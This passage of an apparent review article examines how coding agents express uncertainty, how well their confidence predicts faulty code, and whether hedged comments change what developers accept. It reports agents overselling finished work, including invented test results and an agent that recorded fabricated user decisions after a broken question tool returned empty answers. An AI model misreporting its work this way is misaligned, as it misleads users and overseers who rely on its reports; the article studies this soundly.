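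Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each commit (a saved set of changes). Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the committed code. The researchers argue that users alone must catch unsafe code because agents rarely signal uncertainty. But they did not check whether the agents had left comments or warnings near the flagged lines, and some agents may have done so.

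### Reports that claim too much

A missing doubt is easier to identify in an agent's report on finished work, because the report can be compared with the log of what the agent did. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for "overselling" this way and found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, or about 86. The rate was 0.1% in 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. The two groups differ in users, tasks and models, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the gap.

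An agent oversells when its words would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the log supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against every "severe" verdict and could overturn it. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

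The 1.8% excludes milder cases. In one of the rubric's examples, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working". The agent had never seen the link because the page was behind a login, but it had written the menu entry, and the new version of the site had gone live without errors. Under the rubric, this barely counts as overselling and is not severe. It is also close to what developers ordinarily find in a final report, where most items are true and one is a guess marked as verified like the rest.

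The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* accepts a hedge as an excuse for a claim only if the agent states exactly what it left unchecked. Adding "let me know if you hit issues" to a claim that everything works doesn't excuse an agent that never ran the test suite, but "I couldn't test the browser UI" does excuse an untested page. The vague comment on the date function, `# Should handle most formats`, would fail this standard.

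The same rubric excludes honest hedges from the agent claims that the judge collects, so Transluce's analysis counts only some of the places where a marker was missing and none where one was present. An agent that reports little has little to oversell, so it can have a low rate of overselling and still hedge very rarely. Transluce also found omissions harder to catch than false statements, since the judge has to check the whole session to confirm that something went unmentioned.

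Counting questions can also mislead. In one severe case, an agent ranked among the more frequent questioners in the study because it called the question tool sixteen times to learn the user's preferences. The tool was broken and returned only empty answers, but the agent wrote down a specific decision after each one. It saved these decisions in a file for other agents to follow and presented the user with a summary of "Decisions Captured".

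Severe overselling may be more common in difficult work than in the average session. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the experience of someone who often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks whose results are hard to check. The author found overselling less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex than in Anthropic's models, and says this way of working probably makes such behaviour more common and more visible. These are one person's impressions, so a rate can't be estimated from them.

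### Comments that nobody has counted

None of these studies measures how often agents write hedged comments, or counts TODO comments or placeholders in agent-written code. Such a count would mix doubts with unfinished work. The table shows how the two SWE-chat analyses would probably treat an agent that has to choose a date order.

| What the agent does | Clarifying stop for Baumann and colleagues? | Overselling for Transluce? |
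|---|---|---|
| Asks about the order through the question tool | Yes | No |
| Asks in ordinary text at the end of its reply | Probably not | No |
| Writes `# Assumes day first` above the function | No | No |
| Picks day first and doesn't mention it | No | Probably not |
| Reports that all tests pass without running any | No | Yes |

The third and fourth rows are treated the same in both columns, although a study of uncertainty comments would most need to distinguish these two cases.

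SWE-chat would be a reasonable place to start such a study. Baumann and colleagues replayed every file edit in order and tagged each line as written by the agent or already present. Researchers could use these tags to extract the comments that agents wrote. They would have to read a sample themselves, because a search for "may" would also return comments like `# May return None`. They would also need to estimate how many lines deserved a marker, because two hedges per 1,000 lines would be plenty for routine code but far too few for code full of guesses.

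The closest figures so far come from prose about other subjects. In Liu and colleagues' tests, older models often didn't hedge unless asked. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Newer models may do better, and identifying articles is very different from writing code.

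How often a model states uncertainty may depend on the prompt. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and varied the relationship between speaker and listener. With no roles assigned, most models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When prompted to answer as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. A coding product also gives its model a role and a tone, usually in instructions that the developer never sees, so the same model may hedge more in one editor than in another.

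### Why decisive answers win

Ulmer and colleagues trace part of the preference for decisive language to the examples used to train models to follow instructions. They counted certainty words in 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets. In three, words that strengthen a claim, such as "certainly", outnumbered words that weaken it. But many of the words were neutral or ambiguous, so this is fairly weak evidence.

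The evidence from reinforcement learning from human feedback is stronger. This training uses a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2024), reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with a strengthener and gave negative scores to statements with a weakener. On that pattern, "The day comes first" would score highest, followed by "The day certainly comes first" and then "The day probably comes first".

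Ulmer and colleagues suggest that confident answers probably seem more helpful to the people comparing them. This is plausible because a reader who knows little about a subject can easily see that an answer is hedged but may not notice that it is wrong. Models are then rewarded for leaving out doubt, which fits the flat "Done" of many final reports better than it fits boasting.

This training doesn't necessarily remove a model's information about its own uncertainty. Tian and colleagues (2023), cited in the same review, found that after training on human feedback, token probabilities were less well calibrated, but the confidence that models stated as a number was better calibrated. A model may therefore answer without a hedge by default, yet give a useful confidence percentage when asked.

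These findings concern general text and models that have since been replaced. They probably carry over to chat replies and final reports, which people read and compare in much the same way, and Transluce's results show that recent agents' reports still contain unsupported certainty. But when the reward depends only on whether code passes its tests, a hedged comment gets the same reward as a confident one, because comments don't affect how the code runs. If people or another model also judge how the code reads, they might prefer a file without comments like `# Not sure about the date order`, which can make code look unfinished. Zhou and colleagues' experiment did not test judgments of code comments.

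## Do the markers point to the code that fails?

A hedge in a source file helps a developer only if the code it covers fails more often than the rest of the code. The studies that test this for code use numerical confidence scores that the model writes out or a tool computes, so their results don't apply directly to comments. They do show how much information about a model's mistakes is available to include in a comment.

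### Scoring a set of hedges

Suppose a model writes 200 functions and puts a hedged comment on 50 of them. Of the 200 functions, 50 fail hidden tests, 20 with a hedge and 30 without. The hedges have a precision of 40%, because 20 of the 50 hedged functions fail, and a recall of 40%, because they cover 20 of the 50 failures. A developer who tested only the hedged functions would find 20 faulty ones, compared with an average of 12 or 13 from testing 50 functions picked at random. The hedges therefore help, but the developer would miss the 30 faulty functions that have no hedge.

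Measuring calibration requires percentages. Assume that developers read a hedge as 50% confidence that the function works, and no hedge as 95%. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts outputs into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

ECE = the sum over all groups of (n / N) × |share that works − average confidence|

Here n is the number of outputs in the group and N is the total.

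| Group | Functions | Number that work | Share that works | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Not hedged | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The hedged functions make up a quarter of the total, so:

ECE = (0.25 × 0.10) + (0.75 × 0.15) = 0.025 + 0.1125 = 0.1375

The typical gap is almost 14 percentage points. Developers trust hedged code slightly too little and unhedged code too much, and ECE combines the two errors without showing their direction.

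The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, judges each function separately. The outcome is 1 if the function works and 0 if it fails:

Brier score = (1 / N) × the sum over all functions of (confidence − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0. Each hedged function adds 0.25 whether it works or not, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. An unhedged function adds only (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if it works but 0.95² = 0.9025 if it fails. The totals are:

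- hedged functions: 50 × 0.25 = 12.5
- unhedged functions that work: 120 × 0.0025 = 0.3
- unhedged functions that fail: 30 × 0.9025 = 27.075

These add up to 39.875, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of about 0.199. More than two-thirds of it comes from the 30 failures without a hedge.

### How a calibrated average can miss the fault

A Brier score of 0.199 means little without something to compare it with. Since 150 of the 200 functions work, a tool could simply put "75%" on every one. Its Brier score would be 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which is better than the hedges managed. Researchers express this comparison as a skill score:

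skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the constant guess)

The hedges have a skill score of about −0.06, which is worse than the constant guess. The constant guess scores 0, and a perfect score is 1. Small positive scores can still be useful. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) note that Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the journalism site FiveThirtyEight scored about 0.13 on World Cup matches.

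Always guessing a 75% chance that a function works also gives an ECE of exactly zero, because 75% of the functions work. This guess is well calibrated, but it doesn't help distinguish working functions from failing ones.

A team with enough past results could learn to read a hedge as a 60% chance that the code is correct, and no hedge as an 80% chance. ECE would then be zero, the Brier score would fall to 0.18 and skill would rise to 0.04. Developers would know how far to trust each group, but the hedges would still be on the same 50 functions, so precision and recall would both stay at 40%.

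The same problem arises with lines. If 10 lines in a file of 100 need changing, a tool that gives every line 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which lines to change. AUC, a more direct test of location, is the chance that a randomly chosen good item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the function example, 32% of pairs (0.8 × 0.4) have a working function without a hedge and a failing one with a hedge. Another 56% are ties, so the AUC is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60.

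Most of the studies below correct raw confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to outputs whose correctness is known. If the raw confidence contains no information, the curve gives every output roughly the average success rate. ECE then drops misleadingly to almost zero, a problem that Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". The skill score detects this problem, so the comparisons here rely mainly on skill scores calculated after Platt scaling.

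### Token probabilities

The probabilities a model assigns while writing code are the easiest measure of its confidence to obtain, since they need no further request. Spiess and colleagues tested them on GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, which newer models have long since replaced. The tasks were completing a line of code, writing a short function and repairing a one-line bug. For most tasks, code counted as correct if it passed all the available tests. One set of repairs had no tests, so the output had to match the human fix exactly.

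GPT-3.5's line completions for 50 open-source Python projects passed the tests 33% of the time, but the average probability of their tokens was far higher. Only 52% of completions with an average above 90% passed. Using the average as a confidence score gave an expected calibration error of 0.46 and a skill score of −0.87. Multiplying the token probabilities together gave lower confidence and a skill score of −0.03. After Platt scaling, the skill scores were 0.08 for the average and 0.07 for the product. The product reached 0.15 on the 164 short functions of the HumanEval benchmark, but neither method was much use for bug repair.

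The correction also transferred badly between tasks. When Spiess and colleagues fitted it to line completions and applied it to function writing, skill fell on average from 0.12 to −1.28. An editor whose percentages are well tested for completions could therefore seriously mislead people if it also showed them for whole functions.

An average can also hide the one doubtful decision in a change. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.30, the average is 0.98. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the lowest probability is more informative, because one wrong token can invalidate a repair. They tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model tried to fix 777 bugs and 1,041 security weaknesses in JavaScript and TypeScript, and to make 900 changes requested by reviewers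 of code in nine programming languages. The best results matched the human version on only 40.5% of the bugs, 12.0% of the security weaknesses and 51.8% of the requested changes.

The lowest token probability did best overall. Platt scaling often gave every repair nearly the same confidence when it used whole-sequence averages, but it usually kept a wide range of confidences when it used the lowest probability. Lin and colleagues counted a repair as correct if it matched the human fix exactly, apart from spacing. The success rates and Brier scores they report imply a skill score of about 0.2 for a typical model, which is good by forecasting standards.

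The result was much weaker when correctness depended less on matching a particular text. For the security fixes, one measure was whether the model had moved the code closer to the human fix, and another was whether a code-checking tool's warning had disappeared without new ones. Typical skill was about 0.1 on the first and close to zero on the second, even though ECE on the warnings was only 0.03 to 0.07 wherever the confidence scores had not all fallen into one group. Token probabilities measure how likely a particular piece of text is, so it makes sense that they predict a textual match better than they predict whether the code works.

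A low probability can also be harmless. In the date function from earlier, a model might split its probability between `text` and `value` as the input's name, and either would work. Lin and colleagues think this partly explains their trouble with reviewers' requests, which often allow several good solutions. A single correction curve usually left an ECE of at least 0.14 there. Separate curves for groups of similar requests helped, lowering ECE for Llama-3.1 70B from 0.17 to 0.08 on exact matches.

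These scores apply to a whole revision and don't show where the fault is. Gros and Devanbu tested fault location in December 2025. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solve problems from four benchmarks, then had two stronger models repair the failing programs with as few changes as possible. When that failed, they compared the program with a known solution if one existed. They counted a line as faulty if any part of it changed in the smallest successful repair they had.

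They too used the lowest token probability in each line, but its skill after correction was only 0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.01 for Qwen. The lowest token probability may help predict whether a bug fix will match the human one, but on this evidence it is poor at predicting which line needs an edit. Highlighting based directly on token probabilities has the same weakness.

### Asking the model for a number

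Verbalized confidence is closer to a hedged comment, because the model expresses its doubt in its output. In the 2024 tests it was almost useless. When Spiess and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 its own line completions and asked how confident it was, its answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 and a skill score of −0.92. Correction raised the skill score to zero, which is no better than always predicting the average success rate. On two sets of short functions, the corrected skill scores were −0.05 and 0.02.

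The same model did better on short functions when Spiess and colleagues instead asked it whether the code was correct. They took the probability of the token "True" as the confidence, even when the model didn't write it. After correction, this measure scored 0.14 and 0.11 on the two sets of functions but still zero on line completions. GPT-3.5 evidently had some information about its short functions that its written percentages didn't reflect.

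Before asking GPT-3.5 about a new line completion, Spiess and colleagues showed it five old ones and whether each had passed its tests. Random examples did not help, but examples similar to the new completion produced a skill of 0.08, or 0.15 after correction. A company could build a collection of such examples from its own test results. Spiess and colleagues also suggest recording whether developers accepted each completion, but confidence based on acceptance would predict what developers keep, which is not always code that works.

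Gros and Devanbu's prompt let the model reason first, then required a confidence score for every line. GPT-4o's raw scores were overconfident, with a skill of −0.18, but correction raised this to 0.17. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.61 for token probabilities. So by 2025, a model's stated confidence gave some information about which lines were faulty.

Almost all of the information came from self-contained problems. On HumanEval+, which adds more tests to the earlier benchmark, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.94 and a skill of 0.37 even without correction, but that result depends on only 24 faulty programs. On functions from popular GitHub projects, the raw skill was −0.98, and correction raised it only to 0.03. Developers are far more likely to want help with the project code than with the puzzles, 85% of which GPT-4o solved.

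### Comparing versions and reading internal states

A tool can have a model write the same code again and see what changes, instead of asking the model about its code. Gros and Devanbu took one main answer from the model and generated five more with added randomness. If a token in the main answer also appeared in three of the five, its confidence was 3/5. A line's confidence was the average for its tokens. This method is simpler than R-U-SURE, which also compares several completions.

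They also tested probes. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers while it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, in this case whether a repair would change the token or line. GPT-4o's internal numbers are not public, so they fed its code to two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and used those models' internal numbers instead.

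The table gives the results for lines written by GPT-4o. The skill scores include Platt scaling.

| Source of confidence | AUC, all four benchmarks | Skill, all four benchmarks | Skill, GitHub functions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o's stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Probe of the 0.5-billion model | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
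| Probe of the 7-billion model | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Probes score highest when the training and test problems come from the same benchmarks. In the last column, the probes were not trained on labelled code from the GitHub benchmark, and they lost most of their advantage. Agreement among samples did best there, probably because models are trained on a lot of GitHub code and their samples reflect that training. The pattern was similar for code by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On GitHub functions, agreement scored 0.13, stated confidence 0.00 and the two probes 0.04 and 0.01.

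Checking agreement is also more useful than a probe for writing comments, because the competing versions show what is in doubt, while a probe produces only a number. The extra versions cost money, but a tool can request them all at once.

Even the score of 0.19 may exaggerate how precisely agreement locates faults. Of the 149 failing GitHub functions with labels, 84 were labeled by comparison with the project's own code, and those comparisons marked an average of 64% of each function's tokens as faulty. When most of a function counts as wrong, a method can score well by recognizing a bad function without finding the mistake in it. Repairs by the stronger models were smaller but still changed 28% of the tokens on average. A fairer test would use failing functions with only one or two faulty lines and check whether those lines got the lowest scores.

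### Confidence that code is secure

Security is a harder case, because insecure code can pass every functional test. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. They counted a program as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood every test attack. By this standard, 12% to 15% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, compared with 16% to 17% of Gemini's and 5% to 7% of Qwen's.

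The models' stated confidence was far higher. Averaged over all settings, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. Siddiq and colleagues also measured "False Trust", the share of all programs that were not secure but received at least 80% confidence. This was 34% for GPT-4o-mini, 18% for Gemini and 38% for Qwen. Token probabilities were an even worse guide to security. With randomness turned off, 85.5% of GPT-4o-mini's programs failed the security standard, and almost all of these had a token-based confidence above 80%.

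The study overstates this overconfidence, though, because it asked the model how likely the code was to be secure assuming that it passed its functional tests, then counted code that failed those tests as insecure. If 20% of a model's programs pass the tests and 70% of those are secure, the right answer is 70%, but only 14% of all the programs count as secure. A model with perfect judgement would appear overconfident by 56 percentage points.

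Functional confidence, the model's estimate of whether its code will work, doesn't have this problem, but it was also poorly calibrated. GPT-4o-mini's ECE was between 0.55 and 0.59. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models judge security better than function, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the two questions used different conditions.

Two other methods in the study achieved low ECE but weren't much help. One had each model list possible weaknesses before giving a number. At high randomness settings, this cut GPT-4o-mini's ECE to about 0.07. But at the highest setting, where 12.2% of programs were secure, its Brier score was 0.12, worse than the 0.107 that a constant guess of 12.2% would have scored. The model's estimates had dropped to roughly the right level overall, but they didn't separate secure programs from insecure ones well enough to beat the constant guess.

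The other method generated 20 programs for each task and used the share that passed the security tests as the confidence for all 20. Its ECE was almost zero because it took the confidence from the same test results it was supposed to predict. Gros and Devanbu measured agreement by comparing only the text of the samples, so a developer could use that measure before any tests exist.

Calibration was even worse in larger projects. Siddiq and colleagues gave the models 125 descriptions of real vulnerabilities and parts of the affected projects, then asked for fixes. ECE was about 0.7 for all three models. GPT-4o-mini's False Trust rate was 83%, compared with 17% on the self-contained tasks in the same comparison. Project size may not be the only reason, since the models were also fixing known weaknesses instead of writing new functions, and the projects used four languages instead of one. Telling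 a model what to fix may also increase its confidence that the fix works.

### Using doubt to choose what to repair

If a marker identifies bad code, a model should be able to use it to fix its own work. Siddiq and colleagues tested this on half of their Python tasks. They used the other half to train a correction for the models' confidence that their code was secure. The correction also counted risky functions in the code, such as `eval` and `pickle`. If the corrected confidence for a program was below 50%, the model had up to three attempts to repair it.

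The loop removed few vulnerabilities and often broke code that had worked. Models rarely changed the code when the fix meant replacing an unsafe function with another, such as `pickle` with `json` for storing data. Poor selection is unlikely to be the main reason so few vulnerabilities were removed. At least 83% of each model's programs had failed the security standard before repair, so even a random choice would have sent mostly insecure code to be fixed.

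A comment such as `# This may be insecure` would probably add little to that instruction. A comment that names the call to `pickle` and suggests `json` might help more, but the experiment did not test comments.

### Faithful hedges and accurate hedges

A hedge can match a model's confidence perfectly and still be a poor guide to which code fails. Suppose that in the example of 200 functions, the model's internal confidence really was 50% for every hedged function and 95% for every other one. The hedges would be completely faithful, as Liu and colleagues use the term in MetaFaith, because their wording would match the model's confidence. Precision and recall would still be 40%, and 30 failing functions would still have no hedge. Better prompts or training could make a model's wording more faithful, but in this case only improving the model's judgement or checking the code would catch those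 30 failures.

A less faithful comment can also point to the code that fails. If all of a model's repeated answers put the day first, a comment that calls the order a guess is less faithful by MetaFaith's measure than a confident one. But it points the developer to the line that is wrong if the dates are American.

A probe of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted faulty lines using only the text of the problem and the code. It had no access to GPT-4o's internal states, so it can't have measured GPT-4o's own doubt. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the code, Gros and Devanbu could also probe the model that had written it. That probe had a skill of 0.33, barely above the 0.31 from the much smaller model, although access to the code-writing model's states helped more on some benchmarks that the probes hadn't trained on. A tool that writes warnings about code may therefore not need to measure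 the original model's doubt. It could be a separate, cheaper model if its builders had labelled examples from the kind of project it would check.

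## Do comments and hedged wording change what developers accept?

A hedge on faulty code helps only if it changes what the developer does. The direct test would be to give developers the same code with and without a hedged comment and compare what they keep. No published experiment appears to have done this, either with comments or with hedges in a coding assistant's replies. The nearest evidence is an experiment on ordinary comments in AI-written code and several experiments on hedges in tasks other than code review.

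### Commented code with no doubt in it

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, recruited people with JavaScript experience through Prolific, an online research recruitment platform. Each person received one of five problems from the programming practice site LeetCode, ranging in difficulty from removing duplicates from a sorted list to finding the longest valid run of parentheses. Participants had up to ten minutes to solve the problem alone. They then saw a ChatGPT 4 solution, labelled as AI-generated, and could copy all of it, use parts of it or ignore it while revising their own code. The researchers promised a £1 bonus for high-quality code on top of the basic £2.60, but ended up paying it to everyone.

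Each participant saw a solution that ChatGPT had written after being told either "Please add meaningful comments" or "Please do not add any comment". The researchers kept 173 of the 251 respondents, dropping anyone who had left full-screen mode more than twice or for more than two seconds, and anyone whose code showed little effort. Nearly half of those who remained worked in IT, and another 30% were students in related fields. The median participant had programmed for three years but had used JavaScript for only a year and a half.

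Li and colleagues measured acceptance as the similarity between the code a participant finally submitted and the AI's solution, using two methods. One counted identical lines, ignoring spacing and comments. The other used JPlag, which detects plagiarism in student assignments by comparing the structure of programs, so it still finds a match if someone has renamed the variables. The researchers expressed each measure as a share of the participant's code and as a share of the AI's code. If the AI's solution has 10 lines and the participant submits 20, of which 8 match, the shares are 40% and 80%, meaning the participant used most of the AI's solution but also wrote a good deal of other code.

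The researchers then combined the four percentages into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. That sum captured 83% of the variation and weighted the four percentages almost equally.

Comments raised the score by 0.336. If comments made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 3% of such experiments (p = 0.027). Scores from this method usually have a standard deviation of 1, so the gap is probably about a third of a standard deviation. If so, and if the scores follow a bell curve, a random participant who saw comments would have a higher score than a random participant who didn't about 59% of the time. The printed figures imply a 95% range of roughly 0.04 to 0.63, so the true effect could be negligible or fairly large. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers allowed for age, gender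 and attitudes to AI.

The researchers had expected comments to matter less to experts, who can follow code without them. The estimate for this difference was −0.015, with a p-value of 0.922, and they concluded that comments increase adoption regardless of expertise. The data can't support a conclusion that firm, because the same kind of calculation gives a range of about −0.32 to 0.29. For programmers one standard deviation above the average in expertise, comments might have almost no effect or nearly twice the average effect. The measure of expertise also relied on participants' own ratings and reported experience.

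The preprint appears to contain a misprint. It calls the overall statistical model significant but reports p = 0.46, which is not significant. The reported F value, 2.724, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, so a zero is probably missing. That F value also implies that comments and expertise together explained less than 5% of the variation in similarity. When Li, Treude and Turel (2026) published the study under the same title in the *Journal of Systems and Software*, they kept the finding but limited it in the abstract to "function-level programming tasks".

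Li and colleagues suggest that comments help novices understand the code and that experts take them as a sign of quality. They cite an earlier experiment by Börstler and Paech, in which comments made code seem more readable whether or not the comments were any good. If that applies here, even `# Should handle most formats` could make developers more likely to accept the date function.

Differences in the code itself may also explain the result. The researchers requested the commented and uncommented solutions separately, so ChatGPT may have written different code for each. Pan and colleagues found that comments can change the code that small models write after them. Deleting the comments from one solution would have kept the code the same for both groups.

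The larger limitation here is that every solution passed all of LeetCode's tests. Copying was always a sensible choice, so none of the extra adoption was overreliance, and the experiment can't show whether comments also make people accept faulty code. Another limitation is that the comments explained the code, and the researchers did not ask for any that expressed doubt. They noticed informally that most participants copied the comments along with the code, so a hedge might end up in a project's files without anyone having acted on it.

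### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of hedged prose, though its participants answered medical questions rather than reviewing code. The 404 American online workers each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use the web. Most also saw responses attributed to a fictional "AI system A", which actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that four responses were right and four were wrong.

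One group saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" on half of the responses, in place of the opening "Yes" or "No". A third group saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the response stayed the same. Hedges were assigned at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

| Group | People | Answers that matched the AI's | Correct answers |
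|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, both statistically significantly. The changes for impersonal hedges were in the same direction but smaller and not significant. Agreement is a rough measure of acceptance here, because people who never saw the AI gave the same answer as it did 58% of the time.

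The results are less clear when hedged and unhedged responses seen by the same group are compared. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% when an impersonal hedge was present. With a first-person hedge, it fell only from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some first-person hedges may have made people more careful with everything the system wrote, but this explanation is tentative because the accuracy figures come from an exploratory analysis.

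If this held for code, a developer who finds several hedged comments in a file might check the whole file more carefully, including functions without a hedge. The comments would then have some value even if they were in the wrong places. An experiment that compared only hedged and unhedged functions within the same file would not detect that benefit.

The hedges also affected what people did before answering. In the first-person group, the share who said they had based their answer on their own web search rose from 23% to 34% when a response was hedged. This helps explain how a hedge placed by chance could be useful, since it prompted some people to look up an answer that they could then find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups experiments of this kind by whether they mainly concern scepticism, verification or reliance. The distinction is useful for code because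 a developer can doubt a function, have no quick way to test it, and accept it anyway. Earlier research reviewed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that people rely on an AI more when its output is harder to check. The doubt about the date order is easy to settle if the supplier of the data answers email, but much harder if the column is ten years old and nobody knows where it came from.

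Most participants in the two hedged groups (102 of 186) thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few suspected that it was avoiding blame or trying to appear human. Developers who see the same "please review before use" on every function may well become more suspicious, but a single session with eight questions can't show how reactions change over months.

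First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, lowering their average rating on this from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company that judges its coding assistant by how many users return could therefore have a reason to remove hedges that improve users' decisions.

### Wording and detail in later tests

Reactions can vary enormously with the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

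| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the shares in the list are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. That is enough to distinguish 4% from 96%, but the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance.

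These figures seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that participants still agreed with 73% of the responses that began with a first-person hedge. Part of the difference is that their measure included people who had reached the same answer independently. The fluent explanation and links to sources that followed their hedges may also have reassured people. A hedged code comment is probably closer to the responses in their study, because complete and tidy code follows it.

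Kim and colleagues tested only in English and only with people in the United States. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines confident wording in other languages, where overreliance is also a problem.

A marker of doubt can also raise acceptance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment, again not about code, in which people made decisions with help from a language model. The researchers showed participants the uncertainty of single tokens, relations or the whole output. Token-level information made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Relation-level information did not raise agreement, but people who saw it clicked fewer links and searched the web less. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the uncertainty information instead of checking for themselves.

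The drop in web searches is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found after first-person hedges. One possible reason is that a bare "I'm not sure" leaves the reader with a question, whereas a detailed account of what is doubtful can suggest that someone has already checked the code. If so, a developer who reads a comment listing three assumptions might check those three and trust everything else, including any assumptions the model failed to identify.

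### Two opposed predictions for a hedged comment

These results support two opposed predictions. A hedged comment might raise acceptance because commented code seems easier to understand and more carefully made. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on AI recommendations even when the explanations were wrong. A line such as `# Assumes day first, so 03/04/2026 is 3 April. The request gave no order.` explains the code as well as expressing doubt about it. Kim and colleagues considered whether hedges would make a system seem more trustworthy than it was, but they found no significant change in people's beliefs about its trustworthiness.

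The other prediction is that a hedged comment will lower acceptance because it warns the reader. Hedging had this effect with the medical answers, and developers have at least as much reason as anyone to avoid mistakes they will have to fix later.

The predictions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments behind them made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared code with and without comments, while Kim and colleagues compared a hedged answer with a plain one. Both predictions would be correct if developers accepted the date function most often with `# Dates are day first`, less often with `# Assumes day first`, and least often with no comment, as they might. An experiment that compared only the hedged and uncommented versions might find no difference, because the appeal of a comment and the warning in it cancelled out.

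A hedge in code can also lead a developer to edit the suggestion, which was impossible in the medical experiment, where people could only answer yes or no. A developer who reads `# Assumes day first` and knows that the dates are American can swap two letters and keep everything else. The developer couldn't work out that edit from a vague comment. The date function has three lines, counting the import, and the swap changes one of them, so similarity on the line-based measure used by Li and colleagues would fall from 100% to 67%. The score would show lower adoption even though the hedge had worked as it should.

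Experiments with labels are a little closer to real code review, but the labels mark where code came from, not doubt about it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked practitioners' eyes as they reviewed code. Labeling code as written by a language model changed review time only for the more complex snippets, and the eye movements used to judge thoroughness hardly differed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Tang and colleagues with 28 participants. Labeling the code's origin had no statistically supported effect, while greater complexity made people accept more incorrect revisions.

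With only 28 people, Tang and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the weak results for labels are consistent with the idea that a warning has to be selective to be useful. A label on all of a model's code gives a reviewer no reason to look harder at one line than another. The results for complexity suggest that hedges should help most, if they help at all, on code that is hard to follow, where reviewers accept more mistakes. But a reviewer who takes a hedge seriously will also find it hardest to work out whether anything is wrong in that code.

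### Does the right code get rejected?

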